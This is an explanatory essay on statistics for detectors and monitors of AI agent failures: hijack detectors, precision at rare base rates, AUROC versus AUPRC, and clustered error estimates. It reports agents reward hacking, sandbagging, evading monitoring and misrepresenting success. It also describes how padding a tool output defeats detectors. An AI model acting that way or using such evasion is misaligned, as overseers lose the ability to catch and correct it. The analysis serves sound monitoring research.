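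Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs, and set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They measured recall and the false-positive rate on 1,656 other runs, about half of them attacks, then used the formula above to calculate how far precision falls at lower attack rates. The detectors analyse finished runs, so an alarm leads to an audit after the event. An early-warning detector would have to work from only part of a run and would have more chances to make an error.

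The *behavioural* detector uses ten features, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' outputs. The *combined* detector adds the number of times the agent called each tool. The *sequence* detector applies a small neural network to the order of the calls, and the *text* detector uses the words in the whole record, including the attacker's. The study also covers AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the most recent step serves some purpose other than the user's. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and kept the monitor's built-in rule for raising an alarm.

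| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alarms per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
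| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

On the test runs, 80% of the combined detector's alarms are correct, and its F1 score is 0.79. At a 2% attack rate, it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one, and its F1 score is 0.14. At a 0.1% attack rate, 0.4% of its alarms are correct.

The text detector raised no false alarms in 825 attack-free runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 0.45%. At that rate, precision would still be about 77% if 2% of runs were attacks, but it could fall to about 15% if only 0.1% were.

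Precision also depended on the mix of attack-free runs. Of the 825, 225 were *hard negatives*, meaning attack-free runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. The combined detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary benign runs, so hard negatives produced about 55% of the false alarms despite being 27% of the attack-free runs. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if every attack-free run were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were hard. A company whose agents routinely send files to outsiders or change payment details might be much nearer the lower figure than one whose agents only summarise documents.

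### When the error rates change too

The formula adjusts for a new base rate but assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed. Abbasi and colleagues tested that assumption by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools from detectors that had learned them in training. As the share of calls to familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the sequence detector's from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, their precision would then be only 3.0% and 2.7% even with perfect recall, compared with 2% for picking runs at random.

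The detectors' ranking by AUROC also changed. By the time about half of the calls went to unfamiliar tools, the combined detector no longer led the behavioural one. With no familiar tools left, the sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.674, the combined detector 0.787, and the behavioural detector, which ignores tool names, still 0.830. An operator who had chosen the sequence detector because it started with the highest AUROC of the three would have ended up with the lowest.

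Much of the damage occurred because the sequence detector represents every unknown tool by a placeholder that never appeared in its training data. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of familiarity.

That repair does not make thresholds portable in general. Another detector encodes each step's text with a general-purpose language encoder, so it processes a new tool name like any other text. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar kinds of task. When Abbasi and colleagues left all web tasks out of training and tested on them, the rate rose to 10.6%, which would cap precision at 16% at a 2% attack rate. When they left out banking, the detector's recall fell to 34.5%. They also tried resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain to restore the old alarm rate. After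 the reset, the combined detector had average false-positive rates of 22% to 31%, and at a 2% attack rate the sequence detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

An attacker can deliberately change a detector's error rates. Attacked runs in AgentDrift tend to have short tool outputs, and several detectors relied on this difference. Adding 1,200 characters to the output that carried the malicious instructions cut the combined detector's recall from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence detector's from 68.2% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether agents would still obey the instructions in the padded output.

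The detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel, banking and workplace chat. On recorded runs of five commercial models, every one of them had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined detector flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the benign ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. The task was learnable, since the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

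The wording of the runs accounts for much of this, because a detector can get a near-perfect score on AgentDrift or AgentDojo by learning how the benchmark was written. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of benign runs and 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five stock phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no benign run, so a plain search for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 95% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the search detects attempted attacks but is little help in telling whether the agent obeyed.

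AlignmentCheck, which trains on neither benchmark and does not read the tools' outputs, did transfer. On AgentDojo its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Despite these similar AUROCs, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of the benign runs and the Claude version 3.8%, so at a 2% attack rate their precision would be 9.6% and 32.0% respectively. The precision for Claude is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 20% to 59%) because it flagged only 15 of the 392 benign runs. Some of those alarms occurred because the monitor counted a step as suspicious when Claude declined to judge it. Meta had also evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, which may have inflated both versions' results. On AgentDrift, where Claude flagged 31.3% of the attack-free runs, neither version reached a precision of 10%.

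### AUROC or AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when failures are rare, because AUROC ignores the base rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 can still be wrong in twelve of thirteen alarms. Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier argued for precision-recall curves in 2015, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues argue in *A closer look at AUROC and AUPRC under class imbalance* (2024) that AUPRC is not generally the better measure for comparing models on rare events. They add that it can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common.

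The disagreement is about which mistakes matter most. Each failure has a threshold at which the detector only just catches it. AUPRC is the average precision at those thresholds, and AUROC is one minus the average false-positive rate there. Suppose the highest-scoring run in the fleet is a success, the next is a failure, and improving the detector slightly swaps them. Precision at that failure rises from 50% to 100%, which adds 0.025 to the AUPRC. If the detector's first failure instead moved from 501st place to 500th, the AUPRC would rise by about 0.0000002. AUROC rises by about 0.000001 in both cases, because each swap corrects one of the fleet's 999,600 pairs of a failure and a success.

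How much weight the top of the ranking deserves depends on how many alarms the operator can check. For example, the fleet could use one of two detectors. Detector A gives four of the 20 failures the highest scores and scores the other 16 at random. Detector B ranks 480 successful runs first, followed by all 20 failures.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.20 | 0.02 |
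| Failures among the first 10 alarms | 4 | 0 |
| Failures among the first 500 alarms | 4 | 20 |

An operator who can check ten alarms in the 100 days should choose A, which has a much higher AUPRC, but one who can check 500 should choose B despite its lower AUPRC.

The objection about groups follows from the same weighting. If coding agents fail in 5% of runs and customer-service agents in 0.1%, a good detector will give many coding runs high scores. Improvements in ranking coding failures then occur near the top of the list, where they raise AUPRC a lot, while a large improvement for customer-service agents may barely change it. A developer who picks models by AUPRC could neglect the customer-service agents without noticing.

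Abbasi and colleagues recalculate AUPRC at stated attack rates so that it can be compared between test sets with different base rates. Their combined detector's AUPRC is 0.16 at a 1% attack rate, 0.23 at 2% and 0.52 at 10%, even though the runs and their scores are the same each time. They set the rate by reweighting the attacks, which keeps all of them in the calculation. In an earlier version of the study, they discarded attacks to reach the desired rate, and the confidence interval at 2% was about two and a half times as wide.

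McDermott and colleagues have a good argument against routinely choosing models by AUPRC, but AUROC still doesn't show how many alarms will be false. Neither measure includes a threshold. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting both, together with precision at a threshold fixed in advance. Of the three, precision is the one an operator can use for planning. In their tests, the two versions of AlignmentCheck had almost identical AUROCs, but their precision at the fixed threshold differed threefold.

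### Alarm volumes in practice

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Its source is very probably Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which covers the same subject and the same kinds of misbehaviour, and uses the same example of a $400,000 AI-assisted investigation.

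Hall and Thompson reran tests by METR (2025), whose reviewers had labelled runs by hand. METR's best monitors caught about 80% to 90% of the misbehaving runs at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same false-positive rate, Hall and Thompson's best auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (cheating on the way a task is scored) and around 80% of the *sandbagging* (a model hiding what it can do). Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial, since researchers had told the model to sabotage its work and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning.

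With 3,000 false alarms and 2,000 real ones, precision is 40%. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have that precision at a base rate of 3.3%. In the invented fleet, the same auditor would raise about 2,500 false alarms and 20 true ones, or roughly 128 false alarms for each true one, compared with 1.5 in the reported case.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate has to correct for the auditor's errors:

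base rate = (share of runs flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 6.5% of runs, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is 2%. But if the auditor's true false-positive rate on those runs is 6%, the correct figure is 0.7%. Estimating behaviour this rare therefore requires an accurate false-positive rate, and in the hijacking study that rate varied by far more than one percentage point between types of run. The auditors are better suited to measuring common misbehaviour or comparing two sets of similar runs.

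Base rates in real use depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. OpenAI's internal monitor had raised at most one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 runs by March 2026. That monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its maximum reasoning effort, according to Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*.

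The monitor's false-positive rate at that severity is therefore at most about 0.01%, far below that of any detector in the hijacking study that raised false alarms. The low number of alerts doesn't measure recall, because a monitor that misses almost everything also raises few alerts. If 2% of ten million runs involved severe misbehaviour, there would be 200,000 cases, and 1,000 alerts could cover no more than 0.5% of them. OpenAI and Zhang were probably counting different things, so their figures need not conflict.

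The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. SecurityWeek reported that a high-priority alert at OpenAI immediately pages security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the invented fleet's precision, 31 of every 32 pages would be false alarms, each leading to either an investigation of up to half an hour or an interruption to legitimate work.

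### A second look at each alarm

A company can keep most false alarms from reaching people by having a second reviewer check each alarm first. OpenAI, for example, has an investigative agent and an automated investigation between its model-based reviewer and its human responders.

Suppose a second reviewer with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks the fleet's 516 alarms. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, it passes on about 14 of the 16 true alarms and 25 of the 500 false ones. Precision rises from 3% to 37%, but recall falls from 80% to 72%. Reviewing alarms can't recover the four failures that never triggered one.

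However, the 5% rate applies to ordinary successful runs, and this reviewer sees only runs the detector has already flagged. If whatever caused the detector's false alarms also causes the reviewer to make the same mistake on 60% of them, 300 false alarms remain and precision is under 5%.

The two stages will probably share some false alarms even when they work separately, because some innocent runs are harder to judge. More than half of the combined hijack detector's false alarms came from hard negatives. A second detector with the same error rates, making independent mistakes within each type of run, would flag 27% of the first detector's false alarms, compared with 19% of all attack-free runs.

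The mistakes of similar reviewers are probably correlated. The Llama and Claude versions of AlignmentCheck agreed on which runs to flag with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two accurate judges will often agree because both are right, but at the error rates Abbasi and colleagues report, independent mistakes would produce a kappa of only about 0.36 to 0.51, depending on which runs are compared. The two models therefore seem to have made many of the same mistakes, although kappa does not separate shared false alarms from shared misses.

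Precision could depend heavily on whether the two versions make the same mistakes. Suppose an operator with a 2% attack rate acts only when both the Claude and Llama versions flag an AgentDojo run. If their mistakes were independent, precision would be 71%. If Llama flagged every run that Claude flagged, precision would stay at Claude's 32%.

A second reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it has different information. Checking whether a database still exists is a better test of a deletion alarm than having another model reread the log. Hall and Thompson quote METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who found that the model they used for analysis often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A second model given the same transcript could do the same and dismiss a true alarm. To find out how much a second stage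 helps, the operator has to test it on runs that the first stage flagged, because its error rates on ordinary runs do not apply to flagged ones.

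## Overlapping windows and failures that come in clusters

The precision figures above treat the detector's recall as known, but a test only estimates it. In the invented fleet, the estimate is about the same whatever the unit, while the exact binomial interval around it changes a great deal:

| Unit | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prefixes | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
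| Failed runs | 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| Incidents | 10 of 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% |

An analyst who counts prefixes could report that recall is above 70%, even though counting incidents would not rule out a detector that misses nearly half of them.

The interval is valid only if the prefixes are independent, and they are not. The 80 flagged prefixes came from 16 runs with five positive prefixes each, so the detector must have flagged all five in every run it caught and none in the four it missed. Within each run, the result for one prefix determines the other four, so the data contain only 20 results, each recorded five times.

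The runs are also not independent if one expired password makes several of them fail. An operator usually wants to know how well the detector will do on the next incident, which will probably have a new cause. Only the interval from 52% to 98% is suited to that question.

### Where the dependence comes from

Part of the dependence comes from how researchers cut up a run. If a detector scores the last ten steps and moves forward one step at a time, neighbouring windows share nine steps. Prefixes overlap even more, since each contains the whole of the one before. (Overlapping windows that end up in both training and test data cause leakage, which is a separate problem.)

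Spacing the windows ten steps apart removes the shared steps, but scores still persist within a run. An agent that misreads its instructions at step 5 may still be acting on that misreading at step 35, so two windows with no steps in common can get similar scores because of the same mistake.

Failures in different runs can also share a cause, such as a faulty model version, a broken tool or a badly written task template. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes a framework for educational agents, gives an idea of how common this is. An agent failed 142 times in 500 tasks. For 115 of the failures, the written diagnosis closely resembled that of a later failure, and the other 27 had no later match. Every chain of related failures ends with one that has no later match, so the 142 failures form at most 27 linked groups. But similar wording does not prove a shared cause, so there could be more than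 27 separate causes.

### Effective sample size within a run

*Autocorrelation* is the tendency of values close in time to resemble each other. Call the correlation between one window's result and the next ρ, and suppose it fades to ρ² two windows apart, ρ³ three apart, and so on. An average over *n* windows is then about as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

effective sample size = *n*(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

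With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 windows are worth 333 independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, they are worth 53.

This formula is an approximation for long series, but failed runs are often short. For five positive prefixes with ρ = 0.9, it gives 0.26 independent observations, which is impossible because even a single prefix counts as one. Calculating from the correlations between all pairs of the five prefixes gives 1.17. At that level of persistence, the fleet's 100 positive prefixes would be equivalent to about 23 independent ones if the 20 runs were independent of each other.

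### The design effect of clusters

For failures that share a cause, the order in time matters less than the group they belong to. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if members of a group resemble each other no more than strangers do, and 1 if they are all the same. With groups of *m* cases each, the variance of an average is larger than for independent cases by a factor called the *design effect*:

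design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. In the fleet, each failed run is a group of five prefixes with an ICC of 1, so the design effect is 5 and the 100 prefixes have an effective sample size of 20. With an ICC of 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the effective sample size would be about 33.

When groups are large, even a weak correlation within them greatly reduces the effective sample size. If 1,000 runs come from five task templates and the ICC is only 0.05, the design effect is about 11, so the runs provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, warns that ignoring very small correlations can cause large errors when groups are big.

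Measured correlations between agents' attempts at the same task are substantial. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. They found intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. The highest was for GPT-5 with web search on the 53 easiest questions. At that ICC the design effect is about 50, so the 3,392 runs give about as much information about new questions of this kind as 68 independent runs would. The basic confidence interval they recommend divides by the total number of runs, so it would be about seven times too narrow for a claim about new questions, and it contradicts the paper's own later analysis of the variance.

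That analysis also shows the benefit of spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks. In its example, 400 runs over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs over ten tasks. The example uses an ICC of about 0.83, higher than any the analysis reports, but at 0.5 the reduction would still be 65%.

These ICCs describe whether the agent succeeds, but the margin of error for recall depends on whether the detector tends to catch or miss related failures together. A developer has to estimate this tendency from the detector's hits and misses, and with few incidents the estimate will be poor.

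Giving every run equal weight does not correct for failures that share a cause. *EarlyEval* (2026), which presents a system for stopping benchmark runs early, weights prefixes in training so that a long run counts no more than a short one, and Huang and colleagues do the same for PrefixGuard. Under this weighting, 200 runs that failed because of one broken tool still count 200 times.

### When one incident dominates

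Groups of failures are rarely the same size. If all failures in a group have the same outcome, the effective number of runs is the square of the total number of failures divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. In the earlier example, the nine password failures form one group and the eleven unrelated failures each form a group of one, which gives 400 / (81 + 11), or about 4.3 runs.

The effective number of observations is lower than the 12 incidents because the password incident accounts for nearly half of the failed runs used to calculate recall. Missing that incident would lower a detector's recall by run from 80% to 35%, even if it still caught the same seven other failures. Counting each incident once removes this extra weight and restores the full 12 observations, but it measures recall for the average incident instead of the average failed run.

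The test set with the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and ten unrelated failures is more extreme. If the detector catches all the attackers or none of them, the 710 failed runs provide as much information as 1.03 independent ones.

### An audit of sliding windows

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how misleading overlapping windows are, using programs that recognise what a person is doing from a motion sensor. The data have the same structure as agent logs, with long recordings cut into windows and several recordings per person.

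They first simulated pairs of classifiers that were each right 80% of the time, so any difference a test found was false. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. They applied a standard test, which treats windows as independent, and a Newey–West correction, which allows for correlation over time:

| Overlap between neighbouring windows | False differences, standard test | False differences, corrected test |
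|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

At 75% overlap, the correction removed most but not all of the excess error. When Shi and colleagues repeated the simulation on fresh data with the rules fixed in advance, the error rate at that overlap was 16.9% without the correction and 7.9% with it.

Shi and colleagues then analysed real recordings of 51 people carrying phones and 22 people wearing a thigh sensor. Raising the overlap from zero to 75% produced almost four times as many windows, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which classifier was more accurate. The extra windows probably added information because a classifier is either right or wrong on each window, and a small shift of the window sometimes changes the result. They would have added almost nothing if each window's result were simply an average over independent moments.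 Because the gain depends on the data, Shi and colleagues reject a general rule such as dividing the number of windows by four.

Error rates were much higher when the claim was about new people. In a second simulation, the two classifiers were equally good on average, but differences between people and between recordings could favour one or the other. The standard test found a false difference 72.4% of the time. The Newey–West correction lowered this only to 66.2%, because it accounts for correlation within each recording but not for all of one person's recordings favouring the same classifier. Reducing each person's results to a single number and testing across people lowered the error rate to 5.5%.

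In the thigh-sensor data, the two classifiers differed in accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.36 to +0.50 points for those recordings, and from −4.55 to +4.69 points for new people. The second interval is nearly eleven times as wide, although both are based on the same predictions and the same estimate.

When one simulated classifier really was two points better, the valid test, which compares people, detected the difference only 14.1% of the time. The window-level tests detected differences more often, but they also reported differences where there were none.

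For agents, the equivalent of the person may be a task, a tool or a model version, depending on the claim. Ten thousand windows from three model versions can support a precise statement about those versions, but they provide only three observations for a statement about the next one. Huang and colleagues report how much PrefixGuard's results vary across three training runs on the same data split, which measures randomness in training but not uncertainty about new tasks.

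### Newey–West variance

The correction that Shi and colleagues used starts by subtracting the average from each result, which leaves a deviation *u*. It then multiplies each deviation by the one *h* steps later and adds up the products, giving less weight to more distant pairs. With *K* as the largest distance included, the variance of the average is

(1/*n*²) × [Σ*u*ₜ² + 2 Σₕ (1 − *h*/(*K* + 1)) Σ*u*ₜ*u*ₜ₊ₕ], with *h* running from 1 to *K*

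Suppose a detector is right at four steps in a row and then wrong at the next four. The average is 0.5 and every deviation is +0.5 or −0.5. The squared deviations add up to 2, the products of neighbouring deviations to 1.25, and the products of deviations two steps apart to 0.5. With *K* = 2, the bracket is 2 + 2 × (⅔ × 1.25 + ⅓ × 0.5) = 4. The standard error is √4/8 = 0.25, whereas treating the steps as independent would give √2/8 = 0.18.

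*K* has to be at least the number of later windows that share steps with a given window. At 75% overlap that number is 3, and Shi and colleagues used a *K* of at least 6.

This method fails in the fleet. Shi and colleagues subtract each recording's own average so that differences in difficulty between recordings do not look like correlation over time. Every failed run in the fleet has five identical results, so all the deviations would be zero, and so would the standard error. Zero is reasonable for variation within these 20 runs, but it leaves out all the uncertainty about future runs.

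Applying the formula to the 12 incidents in date order instead would mostly add noise, because 12 independent results can easily produce an autocorrelation anywhere between about −0.57 and +0.57 by chance. The correction could also make the interval narrower when it ought to be wider.

### Block bootstrap

A *bootstrap* simulates repeating the test by drawing results at random from the data, putting each back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst calculates recall in thousands of these samples and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the recall values as the interval. Drawing single windows would destroy their order, so a *block bootstrap* draws stretches of consecutive windows and joins them.

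A block bootstrap needs many blocks, each longer than the dependence lasts. With 933 recordings from phones, Shi and colleagues got nearly the same interval from a block bootstrap as from a Newey–West-type method.

A fleet with a dozen incidents can't meet both conditions. If a faulty model version stays in use for 30 days, shorter blocks split its failures into pieces that look independent. But the 100-day record holds only three 30-day blocks, and drawing three blocks with replacement can produce only ten different samples, ignoring order, so an interval based on them is hardly worth calculating.

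### Resampling whole clusters

A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole groups, such as tasks or incidents. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses it for agent tests, resampling tasks instead of single attempts because all attempts at a task share its goal, tools and environment. When the researchers reran an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks three days later, the average change in success was zero, with an interval from −7.0 to +7.3 points.

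The choice of what to draw affects how often an interval contains the true success rate. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated a benchmark of phone apps. Each task template comes in many configurations, with different data, colours and starting screens, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. When they drew only attempts, their 95% intervals contained the true rate in 17% of simulations. Drawing configurations as well raised that share to 56%, and it reached 95% only when they also drew task templates. They kept the list of apps fixed, so the intervals do not apply to apps outside the benchmark.

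Even a fairly large number of tasks leaves much uncertainty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on 142 tasks with up to ten attempts each, sampling whole tasks rather than individual attempts. For telling failed from successful attempts at the same task, they could rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but could not distinguish 0.53 from guessing.

With 10 of 12 incidents caught, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval for recall from 58% to 100%. The upper end cannot be right, because a detector with 100% recall would not have missed two incidents. If the detector had caught all 12, every bootstrap resample would have 100% recall and the interval would have zero width. A detector with a true recall of 90% catches all 12 in 28% of tests, and in each of those tests the interval would exclude the true recall.

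Incidents of unequal size make the problem worse if the analyst still calculates recall by run. In the password example, 35% of the samples would leave out the password incident and contain 12 failed runs, while others would include it twice and contain 28. The calculated recall would depend mainly on how often that one incident was drawn.

### Clustered standard errors

A formula can replace the random draws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced many language model developers to the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists use. The analyst adds up the deviations within each group, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root of that sum and divides it by *n*. A group whose members deviate in the same direction contributes more because their deviations don't cancel out.

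In the password example, where the detector caught all nine password failures and seven others, the ordinary standard error of recall by run is 8.9 percentage points and the clustered one is 12.3. But if each incident had an 80% chance of being caught, and the nine password failures were always caught or missed together, the true standard error would be 19.2. The clustered formula uses only the observed result, in which the detector caught the password incident and the group's recall was close to the average. It can't account for how different overall recall would have been if the detector had missed that incident.

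*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that nominal 5% tests have error rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number of clusters is always enough. They consider 20 fairly safe in very favourable cases, but 200 too few in bad ones. In one simulation where a single cluster held half the data, the error rate of a 5% test approached 50% even with 201 clusters.

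MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a better version, the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which keeps every cluster in every sample and randomly reverses the sign of each cluster's deviations. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) proposes a correction that generally leads to the same test decisions as the wild bootstrap when clusters are few, though its standard errors can differ substantially from those of another recent method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that clustered standard errors fail in small tests of language models, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly. With 12 incidents, such a model's results depend noticeably on the analyst's prior assumptions.

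None of these methods can make up for too little evidence. Suppose two detectors give the same result on seven of 12 incidents, and the first does better on the other five. Only those five help show which detector is better, and there are 32 possible patterns of wins across them. One detector wins all five in two of those patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, and the comparison could not have reached significance at the 5% level.

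### Aggregating to incidents

The simplest remedy is to reduce each incident to one result before calculating anything. The analyst groups the failures by cause, applies a rule fixed in advance for when an incident counts as caught, and calculates an exact binomial interval from the totals. For the fleet, this gives 10 of 12 incidents caught, with an interval of 52% to 98%. Unlike the other remedies, this one does not require a block length, an estimated correlation or many clusters.

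The interval assumes that the incidents are independent. If six of the 12 occurred under one model version and six under another, and incidents under the same version have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, the design effect is 1.5 and the 12 incidents provide only as much information as eight independent ones. Two versions are too few to estimate the ICC with any confidence. A developer who publishes the interval can at least state how many model versions, tools and task templates the incidents came from, so that an operator whose fleet has just switched to a new version can see how little of the evidence concerns that version.

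## What a dozen incidents can establish

With only 12 incidents, the 95% interval for the detector's recall runs from 52% to 98%. Even if the detector had caught all 12, the interval would start at 74%. Its false-positive rate is far less uncertain, because the fleet has 49,980 successful runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.91% to 1.09%. The operator can therefore predict the number of false alarms much better than the number of missed failures.

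### The uncertainty of an AUROC

AUROC can look more solid than recall because it compares every failure with thousands of successes. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out its standard error for radiologists who needed to know how many scans to collect. For an AUROC of *A*, with *f* failures and *s* successes, the squared standard error is

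[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*f* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*s* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*fs*)

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random failures both score higher than one random success. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random failure scores higher than two random successes. Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly depends on the shape of the score distributions. They recommend *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which give slightly conservative standard errors for AUROCs of 0.8 or more.

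Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.85 and each incident is represented by one run. Then *Q*₁ is 0.739 and *Q*₂ is 0.781. With 12 incidents and 49,980 successes, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.070, so the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 0.99.

The thousands of successes barely reduce the standard error of the AUROC. Each failure outranks some share of the successes, and the AUROC is the average of those shares. With plenty of successes, each share is almost exact, but the shares still vary between failures, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Averaging 12 of them gives a standard error of 0.24/√12, or 0.070. With only 120 successes, it would be 0.071. An analyst who treated the 100 positive prefixes as independent would get an interval of 0.80 to 0.90. An interval that narrow actually requires about 90 incidents, which would take two years to collect at the fleet's incident rate.

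The upper end of the symmetric interval is also a little optimistic. Hanley and McNeil advise an exact, asymmetric interval when the evidence is equivalent to fewer than about five wrongly ranked pairs. Here the standard error is equivalent to that from 26 independent pairs, about four of them wrongly ranked. The exact binomial interval for 22 correct pairs out of 26 is 0.65 to 0.96. With either interval, 12 incidents are enough to show that this detector beats guessing, but not whether it is mediocre or excellent.

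### Two detectors, the same incidents

Testing two detectors on the same incidents removes some of the noise, because a hard incident is hard for both. The *exact McNemar test* uses only the incidents that one detector caught and the other missed. If the detectors are equally good, each such disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements in the same direction give a p-value of 6.25%, as the previous section showed, and six give 2/64, or 3.1%. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, all must favour the same detector.

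| Incidents on which the detectors disagree | Most that the worse detector can win if the result is to be significant |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Never significant |
| 6 to 8 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 |

With 12 incidents, the smallest significant difference in recall is six incidents, or 50 percentage points, as when one detector catches ten and the other catches four. Suppose one detector's true recall is 90% and another's is 60%, and their misses are unrelated. A test on 12 incidents would detect that difference only about 15% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" is almost no evidence that the two are equally good.

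Comparing AUROCs has the same limit. In a follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), the two AUROCs' standard errors are combined with an allowance for the correlation *r* that comes from using the same cases:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

If both standard errors are 0.070, the AUROCs have to differ by 0.19 when *r* is zero and by 0.14 when *r* is 0.5. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, if each method is tested on a separate set of cases, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 abnormal and 176 normal cases per method, even with a one-sided test.

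The operator can still choose between two detectors that catch the same incidents by comparing their false alarms, which are plentiful. If one flags 1% of successful runs and the other 2%, the fleet would produce enough data to show the difference. But the comparison is fair only if the detector with fewer false alarms doesn't also miss more failures, and 12 incidents are too few to establish that.

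### Fitting a model to 12 failures

Training a detector requires more data than testing one. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression, the standard formula for turning features into a probability, is ten events for every variable in the model. Peter Peduzzi and colleagues popularised the rule with simulations in 1996. Maarten van Smeden and colleagues argued twenty years later that there is no good reason for the number ten, since the requirement also depends on how strong the effects are and how the variables are related. But 12 incidents are few by any version of the rule. At ten events per variable, a model trained on the fleet's incidents could have only one variable, and the ten-feature behavioural detector in the hijacking study would need 100 incidents. Features that an analyst tries and then drops also count as variables.

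Having too few events can cause *separation*. Suppose one run in five uses the payments tool, and the tool has no effect on the risk of failure. The chance that none of 12 unrelated incidents involves it is 0.8¹², or 7%. With 20 such independent features, the chance that at least one is absent from all 12 incidents is 76%. When a feature is absent from every incident, ordinary logistic regression pushes its coefficient towards minus infinity and gives every run with that feature a failure risk of zero.

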